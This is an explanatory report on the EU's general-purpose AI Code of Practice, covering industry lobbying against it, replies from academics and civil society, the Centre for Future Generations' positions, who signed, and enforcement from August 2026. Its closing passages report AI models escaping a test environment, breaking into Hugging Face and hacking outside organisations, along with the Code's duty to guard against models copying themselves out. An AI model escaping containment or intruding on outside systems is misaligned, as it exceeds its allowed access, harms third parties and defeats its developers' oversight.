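CFG returned to the shortage of safety research in a separate 2025 submission, *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI in science*. It put the AI industry's spending on safety at about 2% of its research budget, against 50–90% in other industries. This comparison depends heavily on what counts as safety, since a drug trial, for example, tests whether a medicine works as well as whether it does harm. CFG wanted a new European research council to help close the gap and to develop chips with built-in safeguards, such as location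 tracking, that could help governments verify future international agreements. The Code cannot fund any of this, but signatories would benefit from the research because they have to test for deception and loss of control now, with whatever tests exist.

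## How did industry push back, and how did CFG respond to that and to the final Code?

AI companies and their trade associations objected to the Code throughout the drafting. In the last weeks before publication, some also asked the EU to postpone the law behind it. They got a shorter Code, but the duties for GPAI models began on time. CFG made no known public statement on the dispute during those weeks. It later criticised the campaign to delay the law and recommended the Code's safety and security chapter as a model for other countries.

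### Industry's case

In May 2025, while the chairs were rewriting the third draft, ten trade associations criticised it in a joint statement, EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*. EuroISPA represents internet service providers, and the other signatories included lobby groups for software companies, start-ups and large technology firms. They agreed that a code could help companies comply while technical standards were missing, but found several of the draft's requirements "unnecessarily complex, burdensome, and beyond the scope of the AI Act". They objected to compulsory outside involvement in risk assessments, complicated notification and reporting rules, some of the copyright measures, and unclear effects on companies that build on other firms' models. They warned that such a code would discourage companies from signing and so defeat its purpose.

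Industry's strongest argument is that the experts who drafted the Code were not legislators and so had no legal authority to add duties to the Act. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them but does not require outside assessment, which the third draft generally did. A company could refuse to sign, but it would then have to defend its own methods to a regulator that had already endorsed the Code. Still, a code that only repeated the law would be useless, and a company that tests its own product has an incentive to go easy on it.

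The complaint about time was also partly justified. Companies should have had three months with the finished Code before the duties began, but they got 23 days. The Code has an exception for providers that cannot find a qualified outside evaluator, and it suggests keeping a public call for evaluators open for 20 business days. A call opened on the day the Code came out would have closed after the duties had started.

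Some companies then shifted their criticism from the Code to the AI Act itself. On 30 June 2025, 33 start-up founders and investors complained that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form", according to *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025). On 3 July, 46 chief executives of European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the GPAI duties and the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Of these four companies, only Mistral is known mainly for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules probably mattered more to makers of medical scanners or factory equipment.

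Meta announced in February 2025, when only the first two drafts were public, that it would not sign the Code (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*). In July Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, confirmed the refusal, saying that the final Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The trade associations had made the same argument. But Meta had decided before the chairs narrowed the rules on outside evaluation, so it is doubtful that any realistic edit would have won its signature.

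### The replies

On 25 June, more than 40 academics and civil society organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu, an economist, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, they warned that the main developers had sharply reduced transparency and safety testing when releasing models. They asked for compulsory third-party testing, which the trade associations wanted to remove, and for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

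The signatories also argued that a weaker Code would shift the burden of compliance onto start-ups and small firms. This is a good answer to the claim that strict rules hurt small companies. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model usually cannot see the training data or test the model without its safeguards, so it would struggle to find a flaw that the developer missed.

One signatory, Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, compared safety rules to brakes on a car. In ALLAI's *Open Letter*, she said that a true innovator designs a car with brakes instead of complaining about them. This analogy works against people who oppose all regulation, but it doesn't address the objection of the trade associations, which accepted the Act and disputed how far the Code could go beyond it.

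Laura Caroli and Risto Uuk addressed the timetable. Caroli had advised one of the Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting. They pointed out that the chairs had presented an overview of the final text to participants on 3 July, the day of the executives' letter. Companies had also known the starting date since mid-2024, and many large developers had already published safety frameworks. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched industry practice.

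The founders had a point, because knowing when a duty begins is less useful when nobody knows how to meet it. But they had more time than they suggested, since the AI Office could not enforce the rules until August 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explained. For existing models, the law already allowed about as much time as the executives were asking for.

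Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, objected to the way companies had influenced the text. They accused the Commission of meeting privately with a few leading US companies and showing them the latest version while withholding it from the other participants. They thought the Commission had come to measure the Code's success by how many big companies signed it, which gave each company a reason to threaten not to sign.

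Caroli and Uuk called the providers-only workshops understandable, since the companies would have to carry out the rules. Showing the text to only some participants is harder to justify, because the others could not respond to changes they had not seen.

Nemitz and Oueslati also argued that the Commission did not need the signatures, because it could give the Code general validity across the EU. The Digital Omnibus has since removed that power, so a company's refusal to sign now matters more.

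On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individuals signed the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They opposed any postponement of the Act and blamed industry for much of the delay in technical standards that companies were now citing as a reason to wait. But they noted that civil society had long criticised the Code as heavily influenced by industry, and they did not defend it.

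### Who signed

The Commission published the Code the next day and did not postpone the GPAI duties. By late 2025 it listed 27 signatories, according to the autumn edition of the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European developers Aleph Alpha and Mistral. Mistral signed even though its chief executive had asked for the two-year pause. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

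Aleph Alpha had helped to shape the text at the AI Office's invitation. Its *A Signature and a Stance* praised the Code's proportionality and its requirement that developers give information to the companies building on their models. techUK's *EU releases final version of AI Code of Practice* (2025) described the final version as an attempt to answer complaints that the rules exceeded the Act and could stifle innovation.

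Nemitz and Oueslati had predicted that companies would complain and then comply, as Google did after insisting that it could not handle requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten". The list of signatories fits that prediction, but it fits equally well with companies having won enough concessions to make signing worthwhile.

### CFG's response

CFG did not sign the July letter, and its later account of the June letter does not say that it signed that one either. CFG is not known to have commented on Meta's refusal. On 10 July, the day the Code came out, CFG issued a press release about its AI scenarios, *‘Business-as-Usual’ AI future is Impossible, Warns New Scenario Analysis* (2025), which said that current ways of governing AI were failing to keep up with its development.

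In the spring 2025 edition of its *Enforcement spotlight*, CFG called the third draft of the Code "noteworthy progress" but complained that the definition of systemic risk was still unclear. The autumn edition came closest to taking a position on the industry campaign. CFG described the letters from Acemoglu, Hinton and others as "a powerful counter-movement" and credited the Commission with having at first "held the line", but criticised it for giving way a few months later by proposing the Digital Omnibus. CFG asked what this revealed about the balance of power, after so many experts and organisations had fought to prevent a delay.

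The delay CFG describes applied to the Act's high-risk rules, which the Commission proposed to postpone to December 2027 and August 2028. The GPAI duties, which the Code covers, had already taken effect in August 2025, so the campaign for a pause failed on that part of the law.

CFG gave its clearest opinion of the final Code in *AI Preparedness*, an undated report from before the February 2026 AI summit in India. CFG's evaluators considered more than 40 policy ideas and kept 20 that they expected to work across five futures for AI. One of the 20 was to promote the Code's safety and security chapter as a global baseline. The EU would open talks with the US, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and seek agreements under which a company that followed the Code would also satisfy the partner country's rules.

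CFG endorsed the Code but also wanted changes. It recommended quarterly reviews led by experts, so that the requirements could keep up with the technology, and enough resources for the AI Office to enforce them. Quarterly reviews would suit a field that moves this fast, but signatories have to sign again whenever the text changes, so each revision would give reluctant companies a chance to leave.

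CFG also suggested considering a higher computing threshold for systemic risk, as the most advanced models use more and more compute. It named no figure. If the EU raised the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 operations, a developer training on 15 trillion tokens would cross it at:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 parameters

That is about 1.1 trillion parameters, compared with 111 billion today. The change would exempt many weaker models from the heavier duties. But algorithms are becoming more efficient, as CFG's own scenario work had reported, so a higher threshold would also exempt increasingly capable models. On the threshold, CFG was closer to industry than to the critics of the final text.

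CFG rated promoting the Code as politically easy, partly because most leading American companies had already signed. It reasoned that companies prefer one European standard to 27 national ones. But the Act gives them a single regulator for GPAI models whether they sign or not. The rating also looks optimistic because CFG had itself reported a few months earlier that American trade negotiators were attacking EU digital laws as trade barriers.

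The two publications also differ in tone on simplification. In the autumn, CFG warned that the Digital Omnibus could hollow out the laws that regulators were trying to enforce. In *AI Preparedness*, it called the same proposal a concrete way to remove overlapping requirements without losing important protections. These views are compatible if CFG supported the aim and objected to the details, but reading only one would give a misleading idea of its position. CFG also wanted to use the Code's expert-led drafting process to improve other EU laws, so it viewed that process more favourably than the organisations that had complained about privileged access.

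The Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the EU Intergenerational Fairness Strategy* sets out CFG's general philosophy. It calls for a "yes and" approach to regulation and innovation, in which Europe develops new technologies and governs them at the same time, without weakening its existing laws. The submission does not assess the Code, but it lists an independent AI evaluation industry among the technologies and services that Europe should support first. More evaluators would make outside testing less of a burden, and fewer companies could claim that they couldn't find a qualified one.

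CFG also runs a public *Enforcement Tracker*, which records measures under the AI Act and three other EU digital laws. It covers very large platforms, search engines and "gatekeepers", the dominant companies designated under EU competition rules. It could omit an AI developer that runs no service of that size, so it is an incomplete guide to enforcement of the GPAI rules.

In the spring edition of its *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) identified a gap that the Code does not fill. The GPAI duties cover a model's capabilities and safety, but not how a chatbot affects large numbers of users, for example by encouraging self-harm. The EU's law on online platforms does not cover conversations that stay inside a standalone chatbot either. CFG thought the AI Act might be the best place for new duties on such services. It also noted reports that effective altruism,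 a movement whose members often prioritise catastrophic risks, had strong influence in the AI Office. It expected critics to ask whether discrimination and surveillance were getting enough attention, which was also the main complaint about the third draft.

Arq, which took over CFG's Advanced AI work in 2026, has made no known public statement on the Code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the GPAI rules. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and have a model taken off the market, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

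The AI Office also opened complaint channels for the public, companies that build on GPAI models, and whistleblowers. The Code's chairs had asked for the whistleblower channel.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that the Office had been cooperative before August. He says it then expected companies to have their documentation ready and either to have signed the Code or to be meeting its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

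Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The June 2025 letter had called for 100 staff in the safety unit. The figures may not cover exactly the same team, but the gap supports CFG's repeated warnings about a lack of expertise.

Draft rules from October 2026 would at least give the AI Office more time to impose fines. It normally has five years, but each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

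The first serious test began before the AI Office had its new powers. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

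The Act may not cover these cases, because its duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, and a model that escapes during internal testing may not be on the market yet. Both companies have signed the Code, which requires them to assess risks during training and to guard against models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, not for breaching the Code alone.
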